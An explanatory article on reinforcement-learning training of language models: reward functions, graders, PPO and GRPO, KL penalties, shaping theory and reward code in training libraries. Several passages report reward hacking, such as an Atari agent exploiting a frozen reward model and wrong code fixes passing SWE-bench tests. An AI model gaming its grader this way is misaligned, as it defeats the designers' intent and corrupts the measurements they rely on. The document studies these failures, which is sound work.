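# Separating Reward Specification from Learning Algorithms in Machine-Learning Training Pipelines

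## The parts of a training pipeline and the reasons for keeping them apart

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a system attempts a task repeatedly, receives a score for each attempt, and changes so that high-scoring behaviour becomes more likely. For years its best-known uses were games and simulated robots. Since 2022 it has also been a standard stage in training large language models, the systems behind chatbots and coding assistants. These models write text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time.

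Any such training run involves scoring the system's attempts and using the scores to change the system. Engineers usually build separate modules for these two jobs. The scoring follows from a reward specification, the statement of what deserves reward, which can be code, rules, a written list of criteria or a set of human preferences. A component called the grader computes the scores during training, and a procedure called the learning algorithm uses them to change the system. Some researchers see a safety benefit in this division as well as a practical one, because people could decide and inspect a system's objective separately from the machinery that optimizes for it.

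### Policy, reward, return, value and advantage

The system in training follows a policy, a rule that gives a probability to each possible action in each situation, or state. A reward function returns a number for what the system does. The return from a given moment is the sum of the rewards from then on:

G_t = r_t + γ r_{t+1} + γ² r_{t+2} + …

The discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. Training aims at a policy with the highest expected return.

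A language model fits this scheme with little adjustment. *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) defines the state as the prompt plus the text so far, and the action as the next token. The new state is the old text with that token added, so the only randomness comes from the policy, which is the language model itself. The reward is typically zero until the response ends, when the whole response receives a single number. Developers nearly always set γ to 1, which makes the return from every token equal to that final number. A γ below 1 would shrink the final reward more for long responses than for short ones, creating a preference for brevity that nobody had written into the reward function.

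Lambert (2025) explains in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that many implementations simplify further by treating the entire response as one action. Lambert also notes that in classical reinforcement learning the reward was a fixed part of the environment, such as a game's score, and the learner's designer could not alter it, but with language models the designer chooses or trains the reward function.

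The value of a state is the expected return from that state under the current policy. The advantage of an action is the expected return after taking it, minus the value of the state. For example, a policy might be halfway through a maths problem, with a reward of 1 for a right final answer and 0 for a wrong one. If it succeeds 40% of the time from this point, the value is 0.4. If it then writes a line that simplifies the equation, and succeeds 70% of the time from there, that line has an advantage of 0.3.

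Reward and value are easy to confuse because both assign a number to a piece of text. In this example, the reward function is the same whichever policy attempts the problem, but the value depends on the policy and its stage of training. A stronger policy might succeed 90% of the time from the same half-finished solution. A network that estimates value, called a value model or critic, therefore has to be updated as the policy changes.

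### One step of training

Suppose the prompt is "What is 17 × 24?" The policy generates four complete responses, called rollouts, and only one ends with the correct answer, 408.

The grader then scores each rollout. For arithmetic, it can be a verifier (a program that compares the final answer with a known one), which gives rewards of 1, 0, 0 and 0. A request for advice or a poem has no answer key, so the grader might be a reward model (a neural network trained on preference data to predict which outputs people would prefer) or a judge (a language model prompted to score outputs). In each case, the learning algorithm receives one number per rollout and no information about where that number came from.

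Next the algorithm converts rewards into advantages, and last it updates the policy's weights, the numerical parameters that fix its behaviour. Lambert gives the core of the update as a product:

change in weights ∝ A_t × ∇ log π(a_t | s_t)

The second factor is the direction in which to move the weights to make token a_t more likely in state s_t. The size of the advantage A_t sets how far to move them, and its sign sets whether to move them in that direction or the opposite one. The updated policy then generates new rollouts, and the cycle repeats.

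*DeepSeekMath* (2024), a paper on training models for mathematics, uses a version of this formula to compare methods that look different. It argues that each method consists of a data source, a reward function and an algorithm that turns the reward into a coefficient on the update. It adds that existing algorithms "fully TRUST" the reward signal, even though some rewards in complex tasks are bound to be wrong. The algorithm has no other information about what the designers meant.

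Listing the components also makes experiments easier to interpret. The same team found that GRPO, the algorithm they introduced, beat a simpler method that fine-tunes the policy on its own correct answers. They credited this to GRPO reinforcing and penalising answers by varying amounts. But according to their table, the simpler method used rule-based rewards, while GRPO used a trained reward model. Because both the algorithm and the reward source changed, the comparison cannot show how much of the gain came from the algorithm.

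### The KL-regularised objective

A language model enters this process already able to write well, and unrestrained pursuit of reward can destroy that ability. Designers therefore often add a KL penalty, a cost for moving the policy's output probabilities away from those of a fixed reference model. The reference is normally a frozen copy of the policy from before reinforcement learning began. The objective becomes:

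maximise E[r(x, y)] − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref)

Here x is the prompt, y the response, π the policy and π_ref the reference model. The KL divergence is the average of log(π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)) over responses written by the policy. It is zero when the two models agree and grows as they become more different. The coefficient β sets how strongly this difference is penalized. If the policy is 20 times as likely as the reference model to write a particular response, the logarithm is about 3.0, and at β = 0.05 the response loses 0.15 from its reward.

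The KL penalty can define part of the task as well as serve as a setting of the learning algorithm. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues, 2019), which introduced the penalty to preference training for language models, used it to keep the outputs varied and to keep the policy within the range of text where the reward model's scores were still valid. In the paper's experiments on writing style, the penalty was also part of the task. Human raters judged style, and the researchers relied on the penalty to keep the text coherent and on topic, so removing it would have changed the system's purpose.

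The right β can depend on the grader, too. In *Unpacking DPO and PPO* (2024), a comparison of ways to learn from preferences, the standard setting was 0.05. Runs with much larger reward models did better at 0.0325, while runs with smaller reward models gained nothing from the reduction. The suggested explanation is that better reward models are harder to overoptimise, so the policy can push the measured reward further before the quality it is meant to measure begins to fall. The adjustment is small, but it is an example of engineers retuning one module after replacing the other. Lambert reports that many developers have switched the penalty off in training for mathematical and other reasoning, where verifiers do much of the grading.

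### PPO and GRPO

*Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* (Schulman, Wolski and colleagues, 2017) introduced proximal policy optimisation, or PPO, to address a problem with reusing rollouts. Rollouts take a lot of compute to generate, so it is useful to take several update steps on the same batch, but the policy drifts with each step and the updates can become destructively large.

PPO tracks the ratio ρ between the probability that the current policy gives a token and the probability that the policy gave it when it wrote the rollout. It then maximises:

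min(ρA, clip(ρ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) · A)

If ε is 0.2 and a token with probability 0.10 has a positive advantage, updates raise its probability until it reaches 0.12, where the objective goes flat and the token's gradient becomes zero. If the advantage is negative, updates lower the probability until it reaches 0.08. When the probability has moved in the wrong direction, taking the minimum of the clipped and unclipped terms keeps the full gradient to correct it. Schulman and colleagues tested this on seven simulated robotics tasks, scored so that 0 matched a random policy and 1 the best result. The average score was 0.82 with clipping, 0.74 with the best version of a KL penalty, and −0.39 with neither clipping nor a penalty.

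PPO normally uses a value model to compute advantages. Training a language model this way with a reward model involves four networks: the policy, the reference model, the reward model and the value model.

GRPO, short for group relative policy optimisation, drops the value model. It samples a group of rollouts for the same prompt and uses the group's own average as the expectation to beat. The advantage of rollout i is:

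A_i = (r_i − mean of the group's rewards) / (standard deviation of the group's rewards)

Every token in the rollout receives that same advantage. The rewards for the four attempts at 17 × 24 have a mean of 0.25. Their standard deviation is 0.433 when dividing by the number of rollouts, or 0.5 when dividing by one fewer. Both conventions are common.

| Rollout | Reward | Reward minus mean | Advantage (deviation 0.433) | Advantage (deviation 0.5) |
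|---|---|---|---|---|
| The correct one | 1 | 0.75 | 1.73 | 1.50 |
| Each wrong one | 0 | −0.25 | −0.58 | −0.50 |

The update makes the correct response more likely and the other three less likely. If all four had been right, or all four wrong, every advantage would be zero and the policy would learn nothing from the prompt. Dividing by the standard deviation also changes the relative weight of prompts in training. In practice, groups are larger than four, and the DeepSeek team sampled 64 responses per question. According to Yang and colleagues, methods without a critic, such as GRPO, now dominate language-model training.

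The learning algorithm itself has parts that can be changed separately. *OR Else* (2026), which proposes an alternative to PPO's clipping, keeps GRPO's group-relative advantages in its experiments and replaces only the formula that turns advantages into updates. It also lists the convention for the standard deviation among the things that affect the advantage estimate.

### The case for separation

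In *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling*, Leike, Krueger and colleagues (2018) made the general argument for dividing the work this way. They started from the fact that most real tasks have no score. A person who wants help with email or running a business has intentions, and these are often implicit. Leike and colleagues proposed training a reward model on that person's feedback, then training a policy on the reward model. They described this as separating learning what to achieve from learning how to achieve it.

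Leike and colleagues saw four benefits in using feedback to train a reward model instead of training the policy on it directly. One is that people have to rate far fewer attempts. Reinforcement learning needs a vast number of attempts, the equivalent of weeks of play for one Atari game, and nobody can rate them all. A reward model can learn from a few ratings and score the rest. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) had already shown that this could work. Human raters gave feedback on less than 1% of the system's interactions, and between fifteen minutes and five hours of rating was enough for it to learn most of the tasks tested.

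Keeping the reward model separate also helps developers diagnose failures. When a trained system behaves badly, they can check whether the reward model scored the bad behaviour highly, or scored it correctly while the policy failed to learn. These two faults need different repairs. Developers can also switch to a more capable learner and keep what they have already taught the system about the user's wishes.

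The remaining benefit is that users can simply judge outcomes and leave the algorithm to work out which earlier actions led to them, a problem called credit assignment. Teaching by demonstration requires users to know roughly how to do the task themselves, and a policy that copies them seldom becomes much better at it than they are.

All this rests on two assumptions that Leike and colleagues state. The first is that a model can learn a user's intentions accurately enough. They support this by noting that most people learn what others want, and that machine learning, given enough labelled data, has learned other fuzzy concepts, such as the visual difference between cats and dogs. The second is that for many tasks, evaluating an outcome is easier than producing the right behaviour. They compare this with computer science problems such as finding a round trip that visits every point of a network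 exactly once, where a proposed route is quick to check but may be very slow to find. They admit exceptions, such as yes-or-no questions, where judging an answer can be as hard as giving it, but they think evaluation is easier again when the user also asks for an explanation.

The first assumption matters more. Leike and colleagues give a short proof that a suitable reward function exists whenever acceptable behaviour is possible. Their function gives a reward every few steps if and only if everything the system has done so far belongs to the acceptable set, so an optimal policy for it behaves acceptably. The proof shows that a reward function can express the "what". Leike and colleagues themselves question whether such a function could be learned from a practical amount of feedback, and whether a real policy, which is never quite optimal, would come close enough to acceptable behaviour.

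Leike and colleagues also report evidence against their own claim about plugging in new learners. In an Atari experiment, Ibarz and colleagues (2018) froze a fully trained reward model and used it to train a new agent from scratch. The agent's score according to the reward model kept rising while its actual game score collapsed. It had found behaviour that the reward model mistakenly scored highly, and there was no new human feedback to correct the error. This happened even though the new agent did not have to be more capable. Leike and colleagues recommend continuing to train the reward model alongside the policy, which addresses the problem but gives up the idea of a finished specification that works with any learner. They also acknowledge that a reward model may need to be tailored to an agent's shortcomings, for instance to steer it away from unsafe states, and that such a model would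 no longer purely capture what the user wants.

### From 2017 to 2022

The pipeline took shape over about five years. Christiano and colleagues kept the policy and the reward predictor as separate networks. The policy generated behaviour, people compared pairs of clips one or two seconds long, and the predictor learned from the comparisons while the policy trained on the predicted rewards. They wrote that once the predictor supplies rewards, one can use "any RL algorithm that is appropriate for the domain". They used one algorithm for Atari games and another for simulated robots, mostly with settings that had worked for ordinary rewards. Because the predictor kept changing during training, however, they preferred algorithms that tolerate changing rewards, and for the robots they had to readjust the setting that controls how much the policy explores.

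Ziegler and colleagues used the same parts to train a language model, a 774-million-parameter version of GPT-2, with PPO as the learning algorithm and an added KL penalty. They also tested whether the reward model could be finished before policy training started, and found that this depended on the task, even with the same code. For the style tasks, 5,000 comparisons collected in advance worked about as well as comparisons collected throughout. For summarising online posts, human labellers preferred the policy trained with continuing feedback 71% of the time, and summaries from the policy trained on comparisons collected in advance were often inaccurate.

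In *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), the procedure became a repeatable sequence of collecting comparisons, training a reward model on them, and optimising the policy against that model with PPO. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022) introduced InstructGPT, a version of GPT-3 trained by the same sequence to follow users' requests, with a KL penalty on each token to limit overoptimisation of the reward model. Later that year, OpenAI announced ChatGPT, which it said was trained with the same methods apart from slight differences in data collection, and the sequence became the field's common starting point. Verifiers, judges and GRPO came into wide use afterwards, largely by replacing individual parts of this design.

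### What full separation would require

The modules are already separate in software terms. A grader has to return a number and a learning algorithm has to accept one, so any grader will run with any algorithm. But Leike and colleagues' argument holds only if engineers can also replace either module without re-examining the other.

That requirement applies whichever part changes. If the grader changed, the learning algorithm and its settings, such as β, γ and group size, would have to remain suitable without adjustment, and none of them could add to or subtract from what the new grader was meant to reward. If the policy or learning algorithm changed, the existing reward function would have to keep giving its highest scores to the behaviour its designers wanted, including on outputs that no earlier policy had produced.

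## When changing the reward leaves the learned behaviour unchanged

Theorists have worked out which goals a reward function can express and which changes to it leave the optimal policies unchanged. These results assume a perfect learner, which always finds a policy with the highest expected return. The reward function, the discount factor and the environment would determine which policies such a learner could learn, and the choice of learning algorithm would hardly matter. Real learners are imperfect, and some of the results do not hold for them.

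### Which goals a reward can express

Much of reinforcement learning is based on the reward hypothesis, which the computer scientist Richard Sutton proposed in 2004. It holds that any goal or purpose amounts to maximising the expected total of a single number, the reward, received over time.

Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2022), in *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, set out to find exactly when this is true. They describe a goal as a set of preferences between histories, where a history is a record of everything an agent observed and did. The preferences also have to cover gambles, such as an even chance of one history or another. Four of their conditions come from the standard theory of expected utility:

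- Completeness: for any two options, the person prefers one or is indifferent between them.
- Transitivity: someone who prefers A to B and B to C also prefers A to C.
- Independence: a preference for A over B survives when both are mixed, in the same proportion, with a third option C.
- Continuity: if A is better than B and B is better than C, some gamble between A and C is exactly as good as B.

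These four conditions guarantee a utility function, which gives each history a number so that the average ranks every gamble correctly. The reward for a step can then be the amount by which that step raises the utility of the history. This reward may depend on the whole history, whereas reinforcement learning normally uses a Markov reward, which depends only on the latest step.

For that, Bowling and colleagues add a fifth condition, temporal γ-indifference. Putting the same step t in front of two histories must multiply the strength of the preference between them by a factor γ(t), between 0 and 1, that depends only on the step. A Markov reward exists if and only if all five conditions hold, and utility then obeys:

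u(t followed by h) = r(t) + γ(t) · u(h)

The preferences determine r up to a positive multiplier, and they also determine the discount factor γ. In this theorem, γ is therefore part of the goal, although engineers often treat it as a setting of the learning algorithm. This fits the earlier example, where a γ below 1 created a preference for brevity that nobody had asked for.

Some reasonable goals fail the conditions. Suppose a developer wants the most helpful assistant whose average safety score is not negative. Policy A scores 1 for helpfulness and 0 for safety, and policy B scores 3 and −1. The developer prefers A, because B breaks the limit. Now mix each half and half with policy C, which scores 0 for helpfulness and 1 for safety. The mixture with A averages 0.5 on both, while the mixture with B averages 1.5 for helpfulness and 0 for safety. Both mixtures meet the limit, so the developer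 now prefers the one containing B. This reversal violates independence, and no single reward function can reproduce it. Bowling and colleagues give an abstract example with the same structure. They also find that goals that penalise risk can violate the fifth condition, though in their example adding more of the history to the state fixes this.

### Tasks that no Markov reward expresses

In *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021) started from behaviour instead. Their designer, Alice, wants a reward function that makes a chosen set of acceptable policies optimal and all others worse. Sometimes no such function exists, as with the task "always move in the same direction" on a grid where the state is the agent's position and any of the four directions is acceptable.

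A world with two states and two actions shows why. Alice accepts a policy that takes action 1 in the first state and action 2 in the second, and she also accepts the reverse. If both policies are optimal, then both actions must be optimal in each state. A policy that takes action 1 in both states is therefore also optimal, although Alice rejects it.

In small environments, there is often no Markov reward that expresses a given set of acceptable policies. Abel and colleagues drew random sets of acceptable policies, mostly in worlds with four states and three actions, and in nearly all settings a Markov reward could express only some of them. They also give an efficient algorithm that finds a suitable reward function or reports that none exists.

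Bowling and colleagues trace the two-state failure to their fifth condition and note that a richer state can repair it. A language model's state is already rich because it contains all the text so far. A reward function can therefore accept a response that uses British or American spelling consistently and reject one that mixes them, but it cannot compare separate responses. For example, a developer might want a chatbot to recommend each of two equally good restaurants half the time. Expected reward is an average over responses, so if the even split is optimal, always recommending the same restaurant is optimal too. A KL penalty can favour the split because it depends on the policy's probabilities as well as on the response.

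Abel and colleagues also prove that a task can have a suitable reward function in each of several environments even though no single reward function works in all of them. So even with a perfect learner, Alice may need to know where the agent will operate before she can write the reward.

### Rescaling and shaping

If one reward function expresses a goal, many others do too. For example, doubling every reward doubles every return, which does not change the ranking of policies when the objective is expected return alone. If the objective also includes a KL penalty, doubling the rewards has the same effect on the best policy as halving the penalty coefficient β. Practical algorithms also rescale rewards, each in its own way.

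Adding a constant c to the reward at every step also leaves the learned behaviour unchanged if the task never ends, because it raises every return by the same amount, c/(1 − γ). But it can change the behaviour when attempts vary in length. For example, subtracting 0.01 per token favours short responses.

Designers usually want to add something more informative than a constant. If the only reward comes at the end of a long task, the agent may rarely reach it by chance, so they add smaller rewards for signs of progress. This is reward shaping. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, identified a form of shaping that never changes which policies are optimal. The designer chooses a potential function Φ, which gives a number to each state, and adds this to the reward for moving from state s to state s′:

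F(s, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

The proof consists of adding up the extra rewards over an attempt with T steps:

[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + [γ²Φ(s₂) − γΦ(s₁)] + … + [γᵀΦ(s_T) − γᵀ⁻¹Φ(s_{T−1})] = γᵀΦ(s_T) − Φ(s₀)

Every potential between the first and the last appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so these terms cancel. The last term is zero if the designer sets the potential of final states to zero, and it approaches zero if the task continues forever with γ below 1 and Φ bounded. The remaining term, −Φ(s₀), depends only on the starting state, so it changes every policy's return by the same amount and leaves the ranking of policies unchanged.

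A robot moves along a corridor with a start A, a halfway point B and a goal G. It receives a reward of 1 for reaching G, which ends the episode, and no other reward. With a discount factor of γ = 0.9, walking straight from A to G has a return of 0.9, and pacing between A and B forever has a return of 0.

Now the designer adds a progress bonus of 0.5 for every move from A to B. The straight route is worth 0.5 + 0.9 = 1.4. Pacing between A and B collects the bonus on every second move, which is worth 0.5 × (1 + 0.81 + 0.81² + …), or about 2.63. Because pacing is worth more, the optimal policy no longer reaches the goal.

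For the shaped version, let Φ(B) be 0.5 and let Φ(A) and Φ(G) be 0. Moving from A to B adds 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.45, and moving back subtracts 0.5. The second move comes one step later, so its −0.5 is discounted to −0.45, and the loop adds nothing in total. Moving from B to G also subtracts 0.5, which cancels the 0.45 the robot received for reaching B in the same way.

| Behaviour | Original reward | With plain bonus | With shaping |
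|---|---|---|---|
| Straight to G | 0.90 | 1.40 | 0.90 |
| Pacing between A and B | 0 | 2.63 | 0 |

Ng and colleagues also proved that any added reward without this form may make a worse policy optimal, unless the designer knows more about the environment. They traced some well-known failures of shaping to such rewards. *Behavior Alignment via Reward Function Optimization* (Gupta, Chandak and colleagues, 2023) describes a case much like the corridor. The agent received 100 for reaching the corner of a grid and a bonus of 50 for entering the centre, which can lead it to circle around the centre instead of going to the corner.

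The guarantee also limits how much shaping can help. *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* (Wiewiora, 2003) covers learners that keep a Q-value for each action, which estimates the return that follows it. Shaping such a learner with Φ produces the same updates as adding Φ to its initial Q-values, so it amounts to a better or worse first guess. For policy-gradient methods, the family that includes PPO and GRPO, Gupta and colleagues prove that shaping leaves the expected update unchanged and can make individual updates noisier. In GRPO with one total reward per response and γ = 1, shaping has no effect, because the shaping terms add up to −Φ(prompt), which is the same for all rollouts in the group and cancels when the algorithm subtracts their mean.

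### Harmless for which purpose?

Whether two reward functions are interchangeable depends on how they will be used. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2022) catalogues the changes to a reward function that leave various quantities unaffected, including the set of optimal policies. It then compares how much a data source leaves undetermined about the reward with how much uncertainty an application can tolerate. Data that cannot distinguish two reward functions are still adequate if both would produce the same result in the application.

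The paper also extends the 1999 result by describing every reward change that preserves optimal policies in a particular task, a set that includes more than scaling and shaping. In the corridor, a penalty of 3 for moving from B to A would not change the optimal policy, because that policy never makes the move. But the two reward functions are interchangeable only while the corridor stays the same. If someone locked the door to G, pacing and standing still would earn the same under the original reward, while the altered reward would penalise pacing.

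Potential-based shaping preserves optimal behaviour even when the environment changes, but it alters the reward for short stretches of behaviour. The move from A to B, for example, earned nothing before shaping and 0.45 afterwards. This matters when inferring rewards from human comparisons of short clips, though the raters may in any case be judging something closer to advantage than to reward.

### One reward with two jobs

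All these guarantees concern optimal policies, so a change that preserves the optimal policy can still affect a learner that has not reached it. Sorg (2011), in *The Optimal Reward Problem*, gives the example of adding a constant to every reward. Q-learning, a standard algorithm, often starts with all its estimates at zero. If the constant makes most rewards slightly negative, the actions the agent has already tried look worse than those it has not, so it explores more. The optimal policy stays the same, but Sorg reports a strong effect on how well the agent performs in a limited time.

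Designers usually use one reward function both to express their preferences and to guide a learner that has limited time, memory and information. Singh, Lewis and colleagues (2010) raise a general objection to this in *Intrinsically Motivated Reinforcement Learning*. They draw a comparison with evolution, in which natural selection favours animals that reproduce, yet animals also find play and exploration rewarding in themselves. Using one function for both purposes has become known as the preferences–parameters confound.

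The alternative is to keep the designer's reward for evaluation and search for the best reward to train on. Sorg states this optimal reward problem as:

R* = argmax over R in 𝓡 of E[U_O(h)], where h ~ M⟨G(R)⟩

Here G(R) is the agent that learns from reward R, M is the environment, and h is the history they produce together. U_O is the designer's own score for that history, and 𝓡 is the set of candidate rewards. If 𝓡 includes the designer's own reward, R* can never do worse than that reward. The expression depends on the learner G, so the best reward can differ between learners.

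Singh and colleagues tested 54,000 reward functions on an agent in a grid with two boxes of food. The agent had to open a closed box and eat at the next step, before the food escaped. The researchers scored it only on how many meals it ate. The best reward function gave up to 0.7 for having just eaten, and also gave a hungry agent 0.1 or 0.2 for having a box half open. Rewarding this intermediate step led to more meals than the best reward based on eating alone. Some other rewards made the agent keep the boxes open even more of the time, but it ate less.

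*Internal Rewards Mitigate Agent Boundedness* (Sorg, Singh and Lewis, 2010) reports a larger effect. A simulated bird searched three dead-end corridors for a worm. Each time it ate one, a new worm appeared at the end of one of the other two corridors. The bird could plan far ahead, but it could see a worm only when standing on it and had no record of which corridors it had just checked. The experiment compared the designer's reward of 1 per worm with a tuned reward that added a bonus for actions the bird had not taken recently in the same place.

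| Agent | Worms per step | Worms in 200,000 steps |
|---|---|---|
| Acting at random | 0.0060 | 1,200 |
| Trained on the designer's reward | 0.0000086 | about 2 |
| Trained on the tuned reward | 0.0745 | 14,900 |
| Able to track where worms might be | 0.1153 | 23,060 |

The bird whose reward matched the designer's goal exactly did far worse than chance, probably because it planned as if its observations were the whole state and so had no reason to search systematically. The best tuned reward put a weight of 0.147 on eating and 0.989 on the novelty bonus, so most of the weight was on something the designer did not value.

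The best reward can even depend on how long training lasts. In another of Sorg's experiments, an agent could eat worms worth 0.04 each, or learn the longer routine of carrying a worm across the grid to catch a fish worth 1. The agent, the grid and the designer's valuation of each food stayed the same while the agent's lifetime varied. For lifetimes of up to 25,000 steps, the best training reward produced an agent that ate worms. For lifetimes of 26,000 steps or more, it produced one that fished, because the agent had time to learn the routine and benefit from it.

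The conflict goes away for an unlimited optimiser. Given the designer's reward, such an agent already achieves the highest possible expected U_O, so no substitute reward can do better. Sorg and colleagues conjectured that this holds for unbounded agents in general. They illustrated it with a version of the worm task in which the bird could see everything but could plan only a fixed number of steps ahead. Food was never more than eight steps away. At a planning depth of zero, the designer's reward and the tuned reward both produced random behaviour. The tuned reward helped a great deal at intermediate depths, and from a depth of eight the designer's reward was optimal.

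These experiments used tiny worlds, so they give little evidence of how large the effect is in large systems. The logical point still applies to those systems, because no practical learner is an unlimited optimiser. Designers can specify what they want separately from the training signal, but they can't assume that this specification is also the best signal to train on.

### Tuning the training reward against the designer's objective

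People who write rewards often do such tuning by hand, without keeping the two functions separate. In *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design*, Booth and colleagues (2023) showed in computational experiments that a reward function can overfit to a learning algorithm and its settings. They also found signs of this problem when they observed experts designing rewards. A reward that is optimal for one learner in Sorg's sense can be overfitted for anyone who wants to reuse it with another.

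Automatic methods at least record the original objective. The early experiments searched through thousands of candidate rewards, which is impractical for large systems. In *Reward Design via Online Gradient Ascent*, Sorg, Lewis and Singh (2010) replaced this search with gradual adjustments to the reward during the agent's lifetime.

Gupta and colleagues developed a later version for designers who have a reliable but infrequent primary reward and an auxiliary reward that looks helpful but might mislead. An inner loop trains a policy on a weighted blend of the two rewards. An outer loop evaluates that policy by the primary reward alone and adjusts the weights to improve the result. The outer loop also adjusts the discount factor, favouring low values, which encourages blends that give useful feedback early.

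One test of the nested method used CartPole, a task of balancing a pole on a moving cart, where the best score was 500. One auxiliary reward encouraged the actions of a good policy and another encouraged those of a bad one. The nested method gave up a little performance when the auxiliary reward was good, scoring 487.2 compared with 498.9 for simply adding that reward to the primary one. In exchange, it protected against the bad auxiliary reward, scoring 475.5 when simple addition scored 9.04.

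Their comparison with potential-based shaping is less informative because the auxiliary rewards depended on the agent's actions. The 1999 guarantee by Ng and colleagues covers potentials that depend only on states, so it isn't contradicted by shaping's scores of about 9 with the good hint and 500 with the bad one.

The nested method restores a form of separation because the designer writes the primary reward once and the outer loop fits the training reward to whichever learner is in use. This works only if the primary reward is correct and can be computed for every trained policy, as in CartPole. For a task such as giving personal advice, the primary reward would have to come from a reward model or a judge, and the outer loop would also tune the training reward to that grader's mistakes.

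## Rewards written as code, rubrics and model judges

In current training software, a reward function is code that takes a finished response and returns a number. It may compare two strings, run a hundred unit tests or send a request to another language model. Lyngkhoi, Chawla and colleagues (2026), who built a training toolkit named AlignTune, list "reward fragmentation" among the main obstacles in their field. When reward logic sits inside the code for each learning algorithm, it is hard to tell which rewards applied in which experiment. AlignTune instead keeps 43 built-in reward functions in a shared registry. Anyone can then look up what an experiment rewarded, although a name such as "honesty" or "medical accuracy" doesn't guarantee that the function measures that quality well.

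### The reward function in verl

verl is an open-source library for training language models with reinforcement learning. Ding, in *Reward Loop*, a page of its documentation last updated in February 2026, describes a reward function with four arguments: the name of the dataset that the prompt came from, the text of the response, the reference answer, and a slot for anything else, such as the original question. The function returns a score. None of the arguments concerns the learning algorithm, so the same function can serve PPO or GRPO.

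verl supports four kinds of grader. A rule-based grader applies fixed rules, such as checking whether the final answer matches the reference. A discriminative reward model reads the question and the response and outputs a number directly, and for this kind the user only has to say which model to load. A generative reward model, which is a judge in the sense used earlier, writes out an assessment in words. Here the user has to supply a function that builds the judge's prompt, sends it off and extracts a score from the reply. A hybrid grader combines these, for example by applying a rule and also asking a judge.

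A reward manager sits between this function and the learning algorithm. One of the built-in managers adds a penalty for overlong responses, so someone who read only the reward function would miss part of the reward. When a rollout consists of several outputs, the standard managers score only the last one.

Engineers also choose where a reward model runs. By default, it shares the policy's GPUs. The policy then has to finish every response in the batch before scoring can start, so one very long response delays scoring for the whole batch. Engineers can instead run the reward model as a separate service on its own GPUs, where it can score each response as soon as the policy finishes it.

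*Prompt-Level Reward Specifications for Open-Ended Post-Training* (Weng, Hu and colleagues, 2026) measured how much a model judge slows training. One training step took 313 seconds with rule-based rewards and 563 seconds, 80% longer, with a judge that waited for all the rollouts to finish. Running the judge while the policy was still generating cut this to 449 seconds, and switching to a faster judge cut it to 337, only 8% longer than with rule-based rewards. But the judge ran on 16 GPUs of its own, as many as the training run typically used, so these times leave out much of the extra compute.

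### Environments that carry their own reward

Two other libraries package the reward with the task and its tools as an "environment". This suits agents, which may run programs and search files for many steps before they finish.

The AI company Prime Intellect maintains verifiers, a library that handles graders of every kind. A rewritten version, announced in *verifiers v1* in July 2026, divides an environment into three parts. The taskset holds the data, tools and scoring. The harness is the program through which the model works, such as a coding agent. The runtime is the place where that program runs, such as an isolated container. The older design, which Prime Intellect's *Overview* marks as deprecated, combined the dataset, harness and scoring rubric in one unit. Now an engineer can run the same tasks and rewards with a bare model or a full coding agent. *PRIME-RL*, which describes the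 company's training framework, calls the development of environments "fully decoupled from the training infrastructure".

The library places a server between the agent and the model. The server records every exchange, and during training it also keeps the exact tokens and their probabilities, which the learning algorithm needs for its updates. To block known forms of reward hacking, the server can also rewrite what some tools return. The reward function receives the whole record, so it can score the agent's intermediate steps as well as its last message.

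Swapping one part of a pipeline can change what the reward measures, even if the software still runs. A sample task in Prime Intellect's *Environments* asks for the sum of a number and itself, and gives a reward of 1 if the last reply exactly matches the stored answer. The taskset runs with either a bare model or a coding agent, but a model that replies "34" passes, while an agent that ends with "The answer is 34." fails.

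OpenEnv, an open-source framework, puts the reward inside the environment's own server. OpenEnv's *Rubrics* uses "rubric" for any reward component, including plain code. Each component takes the agent's latest action and the resulting observation, and returns a number. Developers can take a weighted average of components, or put them in sequence behind gates. In a coding task, for example, a program that does not compile can score 0 immediately, which avoids running tests or calling a judge.

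The trainer receives the reward as one field of the observation, so the same environment works with several training libraries, including TRL and torchforge. Training code can log each component's score, but changing a component means changing the environment, so the person running the training has less control than they would with a reward function in their own script.

OpenEnv also includes a component that gives each step of an episode the final score, multiplied by γ once for every step that remains after it. This puts the discount factor in the reward module, so an algorithm that applied its own γ to these numbers would discount the same outcome twice.

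### Answer checks and unit tests

An answer checker extracts the final answer from a response, puts it into a standard form and compares it with the reference answer. One answer can take many forms, so a rule may fail to match 3 hours with 180 minutes, or an angle of 0.5π radians with 90°.

*From Accuracy to Robustness* (Huang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) tested three popular rule-based checkers on mathematical answers. More than 99% of the answers the checkers accepted were correct, but they accepted only 86% of the correct answers on average, and 78% on the hardest dataset. They also rejected more correct answers from stronger models, partly because those models solve problems whose answers are more complicated to write down. A checker that is adequate at the start of training may therefore become less adequate as the policy improves.

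Two teams could both report a reward for "correct answers" and have trained on quite different rewards, depending on which checker they used and how they configured it. *Where the Verifier Fails* (Xin, 2026) tested checkers on reference answers rewritten in ways guaranteed to preserve their meaning, so every rejection was a mistake. Four widely used checkers accepted between 53.8% and 95.2% of the same rewrites. Two configurations of a single library disagreed on half of them. In one default configuration, spaces and punctuation caused 93% of the failures on formats it was supposed to handle.

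Unit tests, which run a program on sample inputs and compare the results with the expected ones, tend to accept wrong programs because they miss some errors, whereas answer checkers tend to reject correct answers that their rules do not recognise. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies of grader error, cites an audit of SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software bugs for models to fix. For 28.5% of the sampled tasks, an automated attacker found a wrong fix that passed the tests.

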